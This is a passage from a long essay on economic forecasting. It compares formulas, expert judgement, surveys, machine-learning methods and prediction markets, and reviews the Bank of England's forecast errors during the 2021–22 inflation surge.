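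Grove and Meehl accept that an expert may sometimes be right to override a formula, but they recommend a high threshold for doing so. A broken leg meets that threshold when a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, because nobody doubts the injury or its effect on the trip. A parole board can be much less sure that a prisoner has changed, or that the change will affect his behaviour after release. When Grove and Meehl wrote, they knew of no study that had separated well-founded overrides from ordinary inconsistency in experts' judgement.

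### Overrides of business forecasts

Sales forecasting allows a large comparison of formulas with judgement, because company planners routinely override the formulas' forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Software forecast each product's sales from its past sales, and managers then adjusted some of the forecasts to allow for things such as promotions. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy.

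The direction of the change also mattered. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives separate results for the three manufacturers and the retailer. It reports errors as percentages of actual sales and leaves the most extreme values out of the means.

| Adjustment | Mean error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Wrong direction |
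|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, up | 29.1 → 39.6 | 20.2 → 17.6 | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, down | 46.9 → 26.6 | 20.7 → 15.7 | 28.3% |
| Retailer, up | 32.1 → 64.9 | 21.2 → 43.2 | 50.6% |
| Retailer, down | 40.9 → 28.5 | 25.0 → 20.9 | 20.5% |

At the manufacturers, upward adjustments lowered the median error but raised the mean, because some were far too large. At the retailer, they doubled both the median and the mean error, and half were in the wrong direction. Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast somewhat, since a forecast can be too high by any amount but too low by at most 100 percent. This asymmetry does not affect the share of adjustments in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute the poor upward adjustments to optimism.

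A helpful adjustment doesn't prove that managers had special knowledge. When the retailer's managers lowered a forecast, the median error fell from 25.0 to 20.9 percent, but repeating the previous week's sales would have given a median error of 14.7 percent. The managers may have been making up for a poor formula.

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies, and their results support this doubt. Adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of products. Downward adjustments were again more useful than upward ones, especially when large. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant signals. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes one such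 signal, the label on the forecast. After a poor forecast, managers made larger adjustments if it came from an AI system than if it came from a traditional model.

The results for profit are more favourable to human judgement. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a spare-parts chain, in which letting merchants override the forecasts used to set stock levels raised profit by 4.92 percent on average. More accurate forecasts did not always increase profit, perhaps because running out of a profitable part can cost more than storing too many. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports that managers' judgement appears most valuable when past sales are of little use for predicting future sales, as with new products and volatile demand.

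### Recht's conditions and a forecast of inflation

Recht argues that formulas win Meehl's comparisons almost by definition, because there are only a few possible outcomes, the facts are machine-readable, and researchers score predictions on average over many cases.

His proof groups together all cases with the same recorded facts. Suppose a share *q* of the firms in one group go bankrupt, and a forecaster gives each a probability *p*. The penalty for each firm is the squared gap between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 for bankruptcy and 0 for survival. The average penalty is then

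*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The best prediction is the group's bankruptcy rate, *p* = *q*. If 30 percent of the firms fail, a forecaster who always says 30 percent has an average penalty of 0.21. One who says 10 percent for half the firms and 50 percent for the others, with no information to tell them apart, has an average penalty of 0.25. The inconsistency adds 0.04, just as variance adds to the error of an economic forecast.

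The proof shows that some formula is best, but the formula a researcher has fitted may not beat an expert. The researcher has to estimate *q* from past cases, and the estimate is useful only if new cases resemble the old ones. An expert with extra facts could also divide the group more finely than the formula does. The studies were therefore needed to show that experts seldom gain much from doing so.

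A forecast of next year's inflation meets Recht's conditions only in part.

Inflation can take any value instead of one from a short list, but this is a minor problem because a forecaster can ask whether it will exceed 3 percent. Formulas also did well at predicting grades, which, like inflation, are numbers on a scale.

Most of the facts used in economic forecasting are machine-readable, since statistical agencies publish prices, wages and unemployment as numbers. A budget speech or the threat of a war is harder to put into an equation, although Recht notes that language models can now process written records. An announced rise in sales tax is close to Meehl's broken-leg case, because its date and size are known and it will almost certainly push prices up. An economist is probably right to adjust a formula's forecast for it.

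The condition about averaging over many cases is harder to meet. Burgess had data on thousands of prisoners, but a country has one inflation rate a year. Forty years of annual figures would support only two or three explanatory variables under Dawes's rule of thumb. A central bank also cares about more than average error. It may accept slightly worse forecasts in calm years in return for earlier warning of a surge in inflation.

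Structural breaks are another difficulty, because an economist who hears about one may distrust a fitted inflation equation before the data show a problem. Grove and Meehl would reply that the economist's intuition also comes from past experience and can go out of date just as easily.

Unlike most of the experts in these studies, economic forecasters can look at a formula's forecast before making their own, and surveys combine the answers of many people. In the bankruptcy example, averaging the answers of 32 forecasters would cut random inconsistency from 0.04 to about 0.001 if their errors were independent. Averaging does not remove mistakes that everyone shares, and the Oregon admissions committee did badly even though Dawes used its members' average rating. Still, a panel of economists is harder to beat than one psychiatrist, which may partly explain why surveys have forecast inflation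 better than many models.

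## Tests on past data of models against surveys of forecasters

Economists test forecasting methods on past data by comparing their errors over the same period. In these tests, surveys of forecasters predicted US consumer prices better than a wide range of formulas between 1985 and 2002, even though psychologists had found that formulas usually do at least as well as individual experts. Results for output and unemployment are more mixed, and the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) did badly when inflation surged after the pandemic.

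### How the tests work and what can go wrong

To test a model on past data, an economist fits it to data up to, for example, the end of 1985, forecasts 1986, then adds another quarter of data, refits and forecasts again. The economist can keep all the earlier data, which is called an expanding window, or use a rolling window, which drops the oldest quarter each time a new one is added, to limit the harm from old structural breaks. Surveys need no refitting because the answers people gave in 1985 are on record.

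Tests on past data are also unlikely to overstate a survey's accuracy by accident. People answering in 1985 could not use later revisions to the data or choose a method because it later proved to work. An economist who tests a formula on the same period today can easily do both.

Choosing a method with hindsight can distort a test even more. Suppose 20 formulas are all exactly as accurate as the benchmark in the long run, but luck moves each one's measured error ratio up or down independently, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The best of the 20 will have a ratio of about 0.85 on average. An economist who reported only that formula would seem to have cut the error by 15 percent.

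Luck matters this much because the samples are short. When forecasts of inflation over the coming year are made every quarter, each one shares nine months with the next. Seven years of data give 25 such forecasts but only seven separate years of inflation, and a single oil shock can affect several forecasts in a row.

### Four ways to forecast inflation

Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2005) made the best-known comparison in *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?* They tested 29 formulas and three surveys, which fall into four families.

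- Time-series formulas use only past inflation. One of the four allows inflation to switch between two patterns of behaviour, such as a steady one and a volatile one.
- Phillips-curve formulas add measures of economic activity, such as GDP growth, unemployment or an index built from 65 data series. There were ten of these.
- Term-structure formulas add interest rates, since lenders should demand higher rates when they expect inflation. The most elaborate of the 15 assume that nobody can make a riskless profit by trading bonds of different maturities.
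- The surveys were the SPF, the Livingston survey, which polls economists every June and December, and the Michigan survey, which asks ordinary households each month.

The benchmark was an ARMA model, an autoregression that also uses the error in its last forecast. Suppose inflation averages 3 percent in the long run and was 5 percent last quarter, when the model had forecast 3. With invented coefficients of 0.9 on last quarter's inflation and −0.5 on the error, and a constant of 0.3 to match the long-run average, the next forecast is 0.3 + 0.9 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 3.8 percent. It would be 4.8 percent without the error term, which lowers the forecast because the model treats part of the surprise as temporary.

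Ang and colleagues fitted the formulas to data from as early as 1952 and forecast inflation over the coming year. One test started at the end of 1985 and the other at the end of 1995, and both ran to the end of 2002. The table shows each method's RMSE divided by the benchmark's. Core inflation leaves out food and energy, and the PCE index is a broader measure of consumer prices than the consumer price index (CPI).

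| Method | CPI, from 1985 | Core CPI, from 1985 | PCE, from 1985 | CPI, from 1995 | Core CPI, from 1995 | PCE, from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best time-series formula | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Best Phillips-curve formula | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.02 |
| Best term-structure formula | 1.09 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| SPF | 0.78 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
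| Livingston | 0.79 | 0.66 | 1.08 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Michigan households | 0.90 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 1.34 |

From 1985, the SPF's typical error for CPI inflation was about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the benchmark. The comparison favours the formulas, because the table shows only the best one in each family, chosen after the results were known. Most formulas did much worse. Phillips-curve formulas beat the benchmark in 9 of 80 comparisons, term-structure formulas beat it in 10 of 120, and the formulas that ruled out riskless profits never beat it.

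From 1985 on, the households in the Michigan survey forecast CPI inflation better than any of the 29 formulas. They did badly on core inflation, which excludes food and energy, perhaps because those prices are a large part of what people notice when they shop.

One formula, which switches between two patterns, beat the surveys on CPI inflation from 1995. Its ratio was 0.76 in that period but 1.25 over the longer one, so an economist in 1995 would have had little reason to choose it.

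The surveys were less accurate than the models on PCE inflation, though they had asked about the CPI. A simple correction, which re-estimated the usual relationship between the survey's forecasts and actual inflation each quarter, cut the SPF's ratio for PCE inflation from 1.20 to 0.98. The same kind of correction made its CPI forecasts worse, raising the ratio from 0.78 to 0.96. The SPF's forecasts were biased over the full period, but estimating that bias from a short record added more error than it removed.

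### Why the surveys may have won

Survey respondents can use information that a formula lacks, such as an announced tax change or a poor harvest. More recent information is less likely to explain the surveys' better forecasts in this test. Ang and colleagues argue that the timing put the surveys at a disadvantage, because people had to answer before the latest figures used in the formulas were complete. The formulas also used revised data on economic activity.

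People may also notice a structural break sooner than a model does. US inflation was much lower and steadier after 1985 than in the 1970s, and high inflation in one year became a weaker sign of high inflation in the next. The correlation between one year's inflation and the previous year's was 0.79 over the whole period from 1952, 0.51 from 1986 and about zero from 1996. A formula fitted to all the data since 1952 would be slow to adjust to this change, while an economist who had watched the Federal Reserve bring inflation down could have adjusted much faster.

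Ang and colleagues presume that many of the best analysts use time-series and Phillips-curve models, so a survey of professionals partly reflects the forecasts of such models, with the professionals deciding which models to trust and when to adjust them.

Households are unlikely to estimate Phillips curves, so the use of models can't be the whole explanation. Households may hear professional forecasts on the news. Taking the median of their answers also evens out much of the inconsistency in individual answers, as it does for professionals.

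### Combining forecasts

If averaging people's forecasts improves accuracy, averaging forecasts from different formulas might too. Suppose two forecasts are right on average and each has an RMSE of 1 point. If their errors are unrelated, their average has an RMSE of 0.71. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, because both forecasts use much the same data, the RMSE falls only to 0.97.

An equally weighted average of two forecasts can be less accurate than the better forecast alone if the other is much worse. If their RMSEs are 1 and 2 points and their errors are uncorrelated, the average has an RMSE of 1.12 points. Giving the better forecast 80 percent of the weight reduces the RMSE to 0.89, but the economist has to estimate those weights from past errors.

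Ang and colleagues tried both approaches. Their fitted weights could not be negative, had to add up to 100 percent and were based only on forecast errors already observed. The table gives RMSE ratios from 1995 and leaves out the Livingston survey, which is only half-yearly.

| Forecast | CPI | Core CPI | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF alone | 0.86 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Simple average of all methods | 0.97 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
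| Fitted weights | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Best single method, in hindsight | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

They concluded that combining forecasts generally did not help, because the combinations seldom beat the best single method. But nobody knew in 1995 which method that would be. A forecaster could reasonably have chosen the SPF at the time. Combinations with fitted weights did slightly better than the SPF on CPI inflation, much better on PCE inflation and worse on core inflation. The simple average did poorly because it gave weak formulas the same weight as good ones.

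When Ang and colleagues combined the SPF with the best formula from each family, the SPF received about 80 percent of the weight for CPI and core inflation. The formula that switches between two patterns received almost none, even though it was the most accurate for CPI inflation over the period.

### DSGE models against autoregressions and VARs

Much of the research on DSGE models compares them with other models. In *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013) tested the Smets–Wouters model on US data from 1992 to 2007. They used the data available at the time of each forecast and refitted every model to the latest 20 years.

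Here the DSGE model is the benchmark, so a ratio above 1 means the other model was less accurate. The small VAR contains only output growth, inflation and the interest rate. The large VAR has the same seven variables as the DSGE model and uses shrinkage.

| Variable | Quarters ahead | Autoregression | Small VAR | Large VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| Output growth | 4 | 1.15 | 1.46 | 1.31 |
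| Output growth | 8 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 1.11 |
| Inflation | 1 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 2.66 |
| Inflation | 4 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Inflation | 8 | 0.88 | 1.37 | 1.56 |
| Interest rate | 1 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 8.99 |
| Interest rate | 4 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 2.68 |
| Interest rate | 8 | 1.22 | 1.12 | 1.72 |

The autoregression forecast output growth better one quarter ahead, and the DSGE model did better at most longer horizons, but these differences could be due to chance. For inflation the pattern was reversed, and the autoregression's advantage was statistically significant at most horizons of three quarters or more.

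Economists had often used the large VAR as the benchmark for DSGE models, which made the DSGE models look good. But its ratio of 8.99 for interest rates is suspicious. The shrinkage was supposed to pull the VAR towards the rule that next quarter's rate equals this quarter's, and that rule alone had a ratio of 0.93. The result may reflect a problem with this VAR, so I would not take it as evidence against shrinkage in general.

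The results for inflation also depend on the estimation window. When Gürkaynak and colleagues used an expanding window, the autoregression's ratio for inflation eight quarters ahead rose from 0.88 to 1.55, and the DSGE model became more accurate than the autoregression at every horizon. This reversed the ranking for inflation, although they describe the results from the two windows as similar. The ranking probably changed because the expanding window kept the high inflation of the 1970s in the data, so the autoregression kept forecasting a return to an average that no longer applied.

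Some hindsight remains even when a test uses the original data at each date. Smets and Wouters had chosen their model's equations and priors to suit data up to about 2004, so its forecasts for the 1990s came from a model designed with knowledge of that decade. Gürkaynak and colleagues found that the DSGE model's inflation forecasts got worse relative to the simpler models' towards the end of the test, when less of this hindsight was available. They ended the test before the financial crisis because a model without housing or banks could not be expected to forecast it, so the test leaves out the years when users most needed a good forecast.

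Success in such a test is also weak evidence that a DSGE model describes the economy correctly. In *How Good are Out of Sample Forecasting Tests on DSGE Models*, Minford, Xu and Zhou simulated data from a widely used DSGE model and found that these tests often fail to detect errors in a model. A badly wrong DSGE model can still forecast better than a VAR without shrinkage.

Gürkaynak and colleagues found that all the models they tested made errors that were partly predictable from information available at the time, so a person could in principle have improved the forecasts by adjusting them. They warn that this might not work in practice, since people have biases of their own and their adjustments can add random error.

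### Machine learning before and after the pandemic

A newer test covers the inflation surge of 2021–22 and includes the SPF. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *LGB+*, forecast six US variables one, two and four quarters ahead with econometric models, machine learning and a method of his own. The variables were unemployment, GDP growth, industrial production, housing starts, consumer price inflation and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

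His method starts from a weakness of decision trees. A tree sorts past quarters into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether unemployment benefit claims rose by more than a certain amount, and forecasts the average outcome in each group. Trees can capture sudden changes, but they need many steps to approximate a straight line. Much of what is predictable in economic data is close to a straight line, so with only about 250 quarters of data, a method that uses only trees often forecasts less accurately than an autoregression.

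Goulet Coulombe's hybrid adds straight lines to the trees:

1. Start by forecasting the average for every quarter.
2. Draw a random sample of past quarters and calculate the errors of the forecasts so far.
3. Fit a small tree to these errors. Separately, look through a random selection of variables for the one most closely correlated with the errors, and fit a straight line to it.
4. Test the tree and the line on the quarters left out of the sample. Keep the one with the smaller error and add a small fraction of its correction to the forecast.
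5. Repeat from step 2 many times, then average the results of several complete runs.

The economist does not have to decide in advance which relationships are linear. A simpler version adds one line after every fixed number of trees, without comparing the two to choose which to add.

The first test period ran from 2007 to 2019. The second started in 2021 for inflation, housing and interest rates and in 2022 for the other variables, and ended in early 2025. The table shows RMSEs relative to an autoregression, with the first period before the arrow and the second after it. Kernel ridge regression fits smooth curves and relies most on past quarters that resemble the current one. TabPFN is a transformer trained on artificial data tables, though not on time series. It takes the past data as input and produces a forecast without further training.

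| Variable, quarters ahead | Hybrid | Kernel ridge | TabPFN | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1 | 0.67 → 1.39 | 1.29 → 3.11 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 1.07 → 1.15 |
| Unemployment, 4 | 0.87 → 1.56 | 1.30 → 2.00 | 0.72 → 1.08 | 0.91 → 0.49 |
| GDP growth, 1 | 0.91 → 1.07 | 0.84 → 1.11 | 0.90 → 1.02 | 0.90 → 1.20 |
| GDP growth, 4 | 1.04 → 0.61 | 0.94 → 0.67 | 0.92 → 0.53 | 0.93 → 0.76 |
| Industrial production, 1 | 1.01 → 0.97 | 1.06 → 1.36 | 1.12 → 1.37 | 1.21 → 0.89 |
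| Housing starts, 1 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 1.06 → 0.94 | 1.03 → 1.11 | 1.02 → 0.84 |
| Inflation, 1 | 0.90 → 1.03 | 1.03 → 0.94 | 1.02 → 1.16 | 0.86 → 1.59 |
| Inflation, 4 | 0.91 → 1.18 | 0.88 → 0.76 | 1.12 → 1.01 | 0.80 → 1.00 |

The hybrid's best result was for pre-pandemic unemployment one quarter ahead, where its error was 33 percent below the autoregression's. Most of the gain came from linear relationships. Recent unemployment was the most useful variable, and new benefit claims helped because people usually file a claim before they show up as unemployed in the official figures.

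This is the best of many results, and its test statistic of 1.86 is just below the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. After the pandemic, the hybrid's error was 39 percent higher than the autoregression's.

A false recession signal contributed to the reversal. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022, and several indicators then behaved as they had before earlier recessions. One was the production of materials for nondurable goods, which usually falls sharply before a recession. No recession followed, and Goulet Coulombe reports that only the SPF avoided forecasting one. The SPF's forecasters may have understood that supply disruptions had made the indicators unreliable, or they may have been right only because they hardly ever forecast a fall in output several quarters ahead.

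Goulet Coulombe concludes that the SPF did well in both periods except on inflation. His figures for GDP growth do not fit this, since the SPF's forecasts one and two quarters ahead were less accurate than the autoregression's after the pandemic. The next table counts how often each method had a smaller error than the SPF, across the five variables the survey covers and all three horizons.

| Method | Beat the SPF, 2007–2019 (of 15) | Beat the SPF after the pandemic (of 15) |
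|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 7 | 6 |
| Random forest (average of many trees) | 6 | 7 |
| Boosted trees without straight lines | 6 | 3 |
| Hybrid with a contest at each step | 5 | 5 |
| Hybrid with a fixed schedule | 6 | 6 |
| Kernel ridge | 6 | 9 |
| Neural network | 6 | 5 |
| TabPFN | 9 | 8 |

TabPFN was the only method to beat the SPF more often than not in both periods, and its lead was small. The plain autoregression did about as well against the survey as most of the machine-learning methods.

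The later results cover only 13 or 17 quarters, and the autoregression performed very badly on unemployment and industrial production. A method could therefore have a low ratio for these variables and still make large errors.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people bet money on their forecasts. Kalshi, a US exchange that opened in 2021, sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. In July 2025, it cost $0.40 to buy a contract that paid out if the upper limit of the Federal Reserve's target rate was above 4 percent after its December meeting. The contract for a limit above 4.25 percent cost $0.22. The $0.18 difference implies an 18 percent chance that the limit would be exactly 4.25 percent. Repeating this for other rates gives a probability for every possible decision.

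*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares these prices with surveys and with interest rate futures, an older kind of contract.

| Forecast | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve's rate, about 150 days ahead | New York Fed survey | About equally accurate |
| Federal Reserve's rate, one day ahead | Interest-rate futures | Kalshi more accurate |
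| CPI inflation, next release | Bloomberg survey of economists | Kalshi more accurate |
| Core CPI inflation, next release | Bloomberg survey of economists | About equally accurate |
| Unemployment, next release | Bloomberg survey of economists | About equally accurate |

Both of Kalshi's leads were statistically significant. At every meeting since 2022, the Federal Reserve chose the outcome that Kalshi traders had thought most likely the day before. The comparison is slightly unfair to futures, because a futures price gives an average of the possible outcomes. If traders see a 90 percent chance of no change and a 10 percent chance of a quarter-point cut, the average is 0.025 points too low when the rate stays the same, even though the traders thought no change was most likely.

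Kalshi's advantage on CPI inflation may come partly from timing. Bloomberg collects each economist's forecast once before a release, while Kalshi traders can see the survey and keep trading as news comes in. Speed is the market's most useful feature. In the summer of 2025, the implied chance of a rate cut in July rose to 25 percent after remarks by two Federal Reserve governors, then fell when a jobs report was stronger than expected. The New York Fed survey, by contrast, takes place only about every six weeks.

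Market prices reflect more than traders' forecasts. People who would lose money from high inflation may pay extra for a contract that pays out when inflation is high, which makes high inflation look more likely than traders believe it is. Few people trade contracts on extreme outcomes, so those prices can be out of date. The record is also short, with eight scheduled Federal Reserve meetings a year.

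### When formulas win and when people do

Surveys seem to forecast inflation best when it is fairly low and steady. The Livingston survey is the only one in Ang and colleagues' study that goes back to the 1950s. Its RMSE was 21 percent below the ARMA benchmark's from 1986 to 2002, but 5 percent above it from 1960 to 1985, when the survey missed large increases in inflation in the late 1960s and twice in the 1970s. The SPF's large errors after the pandemic fit the same pattern. When inflation rises quickly, forecasts from a formula that relies on recent inflation rise too, while people may keep expecting a return to normal. This conclusion is tentative because there have been few such surges, but a central bank most needs a good inflation forecast during them.

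For the rest of the economy, formulas do best one quarter ahead when one series leads another almost mechanically, as benefit claims lead unemployment and building permits lead housing starts. People do better when a familiar signal stops working and they can see why. This probably helped the SPF forecast unemployment a year ahead after the pandemic, with an error half the autoregression's. GDP growth does not clearly fit this pattern. According to research cited by Ang and colleagues, the SPF forecast it much better than an autoregression before 1985 and worse afterwards. In Goulet Coulombe's test, the SPF was better again from 2007 to 2019.

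A forecaster can't know whether the next few years will be calm. This is a good reason to combine a survey with a simple formula, weighting each according to its past errors, and to pay particular attention when their inflation forecasts begin to differ.

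## The record of forecasts used by central banks

Central banks forecast with both models and judgement, so their record isn't a clean test of either. But the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) have both traced the errors in their old forecasts, and their findings show what goes wrong in forecasts used for real decisions. In the inflation surge of 2021–22, much of the Bank of England's initial error came from energy and other world prices that it had not foreseen. Both banks also found that their models understated how strongly firms and workers would react.

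### How the Bank of England makes a forecast

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), whose nine members set interest rates, publishes a forecast every quarter. Bernanke and the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) both describe the main steps in producing it.

1. Staff take the previous forecast and update it for new data.
2. They estimate the last quarter and the current one with statistical models that use monthly figures and business surveys. For inflation, they add up separate forecasts for detailed groups of goods and services.
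3. They add the conditioning assumptions, using market expectations for interest rates and energy prices, and announced policy for taxes and spending.
4. COMPASS, the Bank's DSGE model, extends the forecast to three years. Side models fill its gaps. One works out unemployment, for example, and another estimates how interest rates and credit conditions affect households, companies and banks.
5. Staff and MPC members adjust the results where they think the models have missed something.

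Of the six other central banks in Bernanke's review, Norway's and New Zealand's centre their forecasting on a DSGE model, while some others use semi-structural models. At the ECB and the US Federal Reserve, staff make the forecast with little or no input from policymakers.

Some of the Bank's errors come from the conditioning assumptions its forecasters must use, which sometimes produce a forecast that the MPC itself doesn't believe. In February 2021 the Bank forecast high unemployment because the furlough scheme, which subsidised the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic, was officially due to end. Most people expected the government to extend the scheme, which it soon did. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession, assuming that ministers would do nothing to help with energy bills. In November 2022 it forecast another long recession, largely because markets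 expected higher interest rates than the MPC probably did.

### How large the errors were

Bernanke compared the Bank's forecasts with those of the other central banks and of Consensus Economics, a firm that averages the forecasts of a large panel. The table shows the RMSEs of their inflation forecasts one year ahead, in percentage points. It leaves out the Federal Reserve, whose forecasts are for fixed dates and allow only one like-for-like comparison a year.

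| Forecaster | 2015–19 | 2020 Q1–2021 Q1 | 2021 Q2–2023 Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| Consensus panel, UK inflation | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |
| ECB | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |

The Bank's typical error grew about sevenfold between the first period and the last, but stayed in the middle of the group. Accuracy varied more between banks for forecasts of output growth. From mid-2021, the RMSE of the Bank's one-year-ahead growth forecasts was 3.75 percentage points, compared with 0.99 for Norway's central bank and 4.99 for the ECB. These comparisons are rough because the shocks hit some countries harder than others. Higher natural gas prices, for example, did more damage in the UK and the euro area than in the United States.

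Bernanke concluded that global shocks caused most of the errors, since forecasters everywhere missed in the same direction at the same time. But a shared mistake would produce the same pattern, and he accepts that any weakness in method was common to central banks in general. The Consensus panel's errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's, but this doesn't settle the question either, because panel members can read the Bank's published forecast before they make their own.

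Forecasts produced by formulas are a more independent comparison. Bank staff ran three models on the data available at each forecast date from 2015 to 2025. The table shows each model's RMSE divided by the Bank's, so a value above 1 means the Bank was more accurate. The VAR has 20 variables and uses shrinkage.

| Variable | Horizon | Autoregression | VAR | COMPASS alone | Outside forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
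| Inflation | Current quarter | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.1 | – |
| Inflation | 1 year | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Inflation | 2 years | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Output growth | Current quarter | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | – |
| Output growth | 1 year | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Output growth | 2 years | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | 1 year | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | – |
| Wage growth | 2 years | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | – |
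| Unemployment | Current quarter | 0.3 | – | – | – |
| Unemployment | 1 year | 0.8 | – | – | 1.1 |
| Unemployment | 2 years | 1.2 | – | – | 1.2 |

The Bank's forecasts were best for the current quarter, when its staff could use monthly figures and surveys. Judgement also greatly improved its forecasts of output during the pandemic. A national lockdown is like Meehl's broken leg, because everyone knows it is happening and that it will cut output. Two years ahead, the Bank forecast inflation and output growth no better than an autoregression did. This fits the evidence that professional forecasts are informative for only a few quarters.

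The autoregression was far better at estimating current unemployment, partly because the government kept moving the end date of the furlough scheme. Its estimates assumed that unemployment would stay roughly where it was, so they didn't depend on when the scheme would end.

COMPASS alone did slightly better than the Bank's full process at forecasting inflation two years ahead, but the test overstated the model's accuracy. Staff used a 2025 version, whose designers had already seen the energy crisis. They also gave it the Bank's own short-term forecasts, which extended beyond the current quarter, as a starting point.

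All the inflation ratios depend heavily on a single surge in inflation, which dominates the errors over the whole decade. The Bank's RMSE one year ahead was 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.7 points in 2022–25, so its average squared error was about 38 times as large in the later period.

Some errors were regular enough that the Bank might have corrected them. Unemployment was lower than forecast one year ahead by an average of 0.4 percentage points in 2015–19 and 0.3 points in 2022–25. If the Bank had cut all its later unemployment forecasts by 0.4 points, their RMSE would have been roughly a tenth lower. The same correction would have made the wage forecasts worse, because wage growth was 0.8 points lower than forecast two years ahead before the pandemic but 3.1 points higher afterwards.

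### Splitting an error into its causes

A central bank can separate the effect of wrong assumptions from other causes of a forecast error by rerunning the forecast with the true values in place of the assumed ones. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Bank of England's forecast of August 2021. In that forecast, inflation peaked at 4.0 percent at the end of 2021 and then returned gradually to the 2 percent target. Inflation averaged 10.8 percent in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter.

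In effect, Abiry and colleagues replaced the assumed path of energy prices in COMPASS with the actual one and measured how much the inflation forecast rose. They did the same for the other assumptions in the model.

| Source of the error | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Energy prices | +3.9 |
| Other world prices | +1.9 |
| Weaker pound | +0.4 |
| Remaining assumptions, including interest rates | −0.5 |
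| **All assumptions together** | **+5.7** |
| Left over | +2.5 |
| **Total error** | **+8.2** |

The remaining 2.5 points could come from faults in the models, poor judgement or shocks that none of the assumptions covers. The rerun cannot separate these possible causes.

The split also depends on the model. Using the models in place in August 2021, the Bank of England's own report estimated that world export prices explained only about 1 point of the error. Staff estimated that export prices had added a further 2 points because firms passed higher costs on to British shoppers faster and more fully than those models allowed. The Bank includes these 2 points when it concludes that energy prices and other global factors broadly account for the peak error. But a forecaster using the Bank's models would have missed them even with exact knowledge of future export prices, so they are better counted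 as an error in the models.

Wrong assumptions explain even less of the forecast errors after the peak. In forecasts made from August 2021 onwards, inflation two years ahead was on average nearly 2 percentage points higher than forecast, and wage growth nearly 3 points higher. Energy prices can't be the reason, because they fell faster than the Bank had assumed in many of these forecasts, which should have made inflation lower than forecast.

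The Bank's main explanation is that high inflation led workers to seek higher pay, which raised firms' costs and pushed prices up again. Economists call these second-round effects. Using a model that Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard had developed for the United States, Bank staff estimated that second-round effects added nearly 1 point to UK inflation in late 2023. The Bank also thinks that wage and price setting may have changed more permanently. It will be hard to choose between these explanations because the report had only 13 forecast errors at the one-year horizon and five at the three-year horizon, and they overlap.

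Splitting an error is harder still for variables that policy affects. In August 2021, markets expected the Bank to raise its interest rate by 0.45 points, but it raised the rate by 5.15 points. In Abiry and colleagues' rerun, this difference had lowered output by as much as 2.3 percent by the third quarter of 2024. By this measure, the wrong assumption about interest rates was a major cause of the error in the output forecast. But the Bank raised rates because inflation was so high, so the output error was partly a consequence of the inflation error. Abiry and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the path of interest rates removes this feedback.

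A central bank's forecast errors are an imperfect measure of how useful its forecasts were. Suppose a bank correctly forecasts that inflation will reach 5 percent if interest rates follow the path markets expect, so it raises rates further and holds inflation to 3 percent. The record will show an error of 2 points, even though the forecast helped the bank limit inflation.

### COMPASS and the judgement added to it

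Bernanke found the most serious problems in the models and software behind the forecast. COMPASS had no detailed treatment of banks or energy, the two sectors behind the largest shocks of the previous fifteen years. It assumed that people always expect inflation to be 2 percent in the long run, so inflation in the model tended to return to target whatever happened. It generally predicted faster recoveries from shocks than actually occurred.

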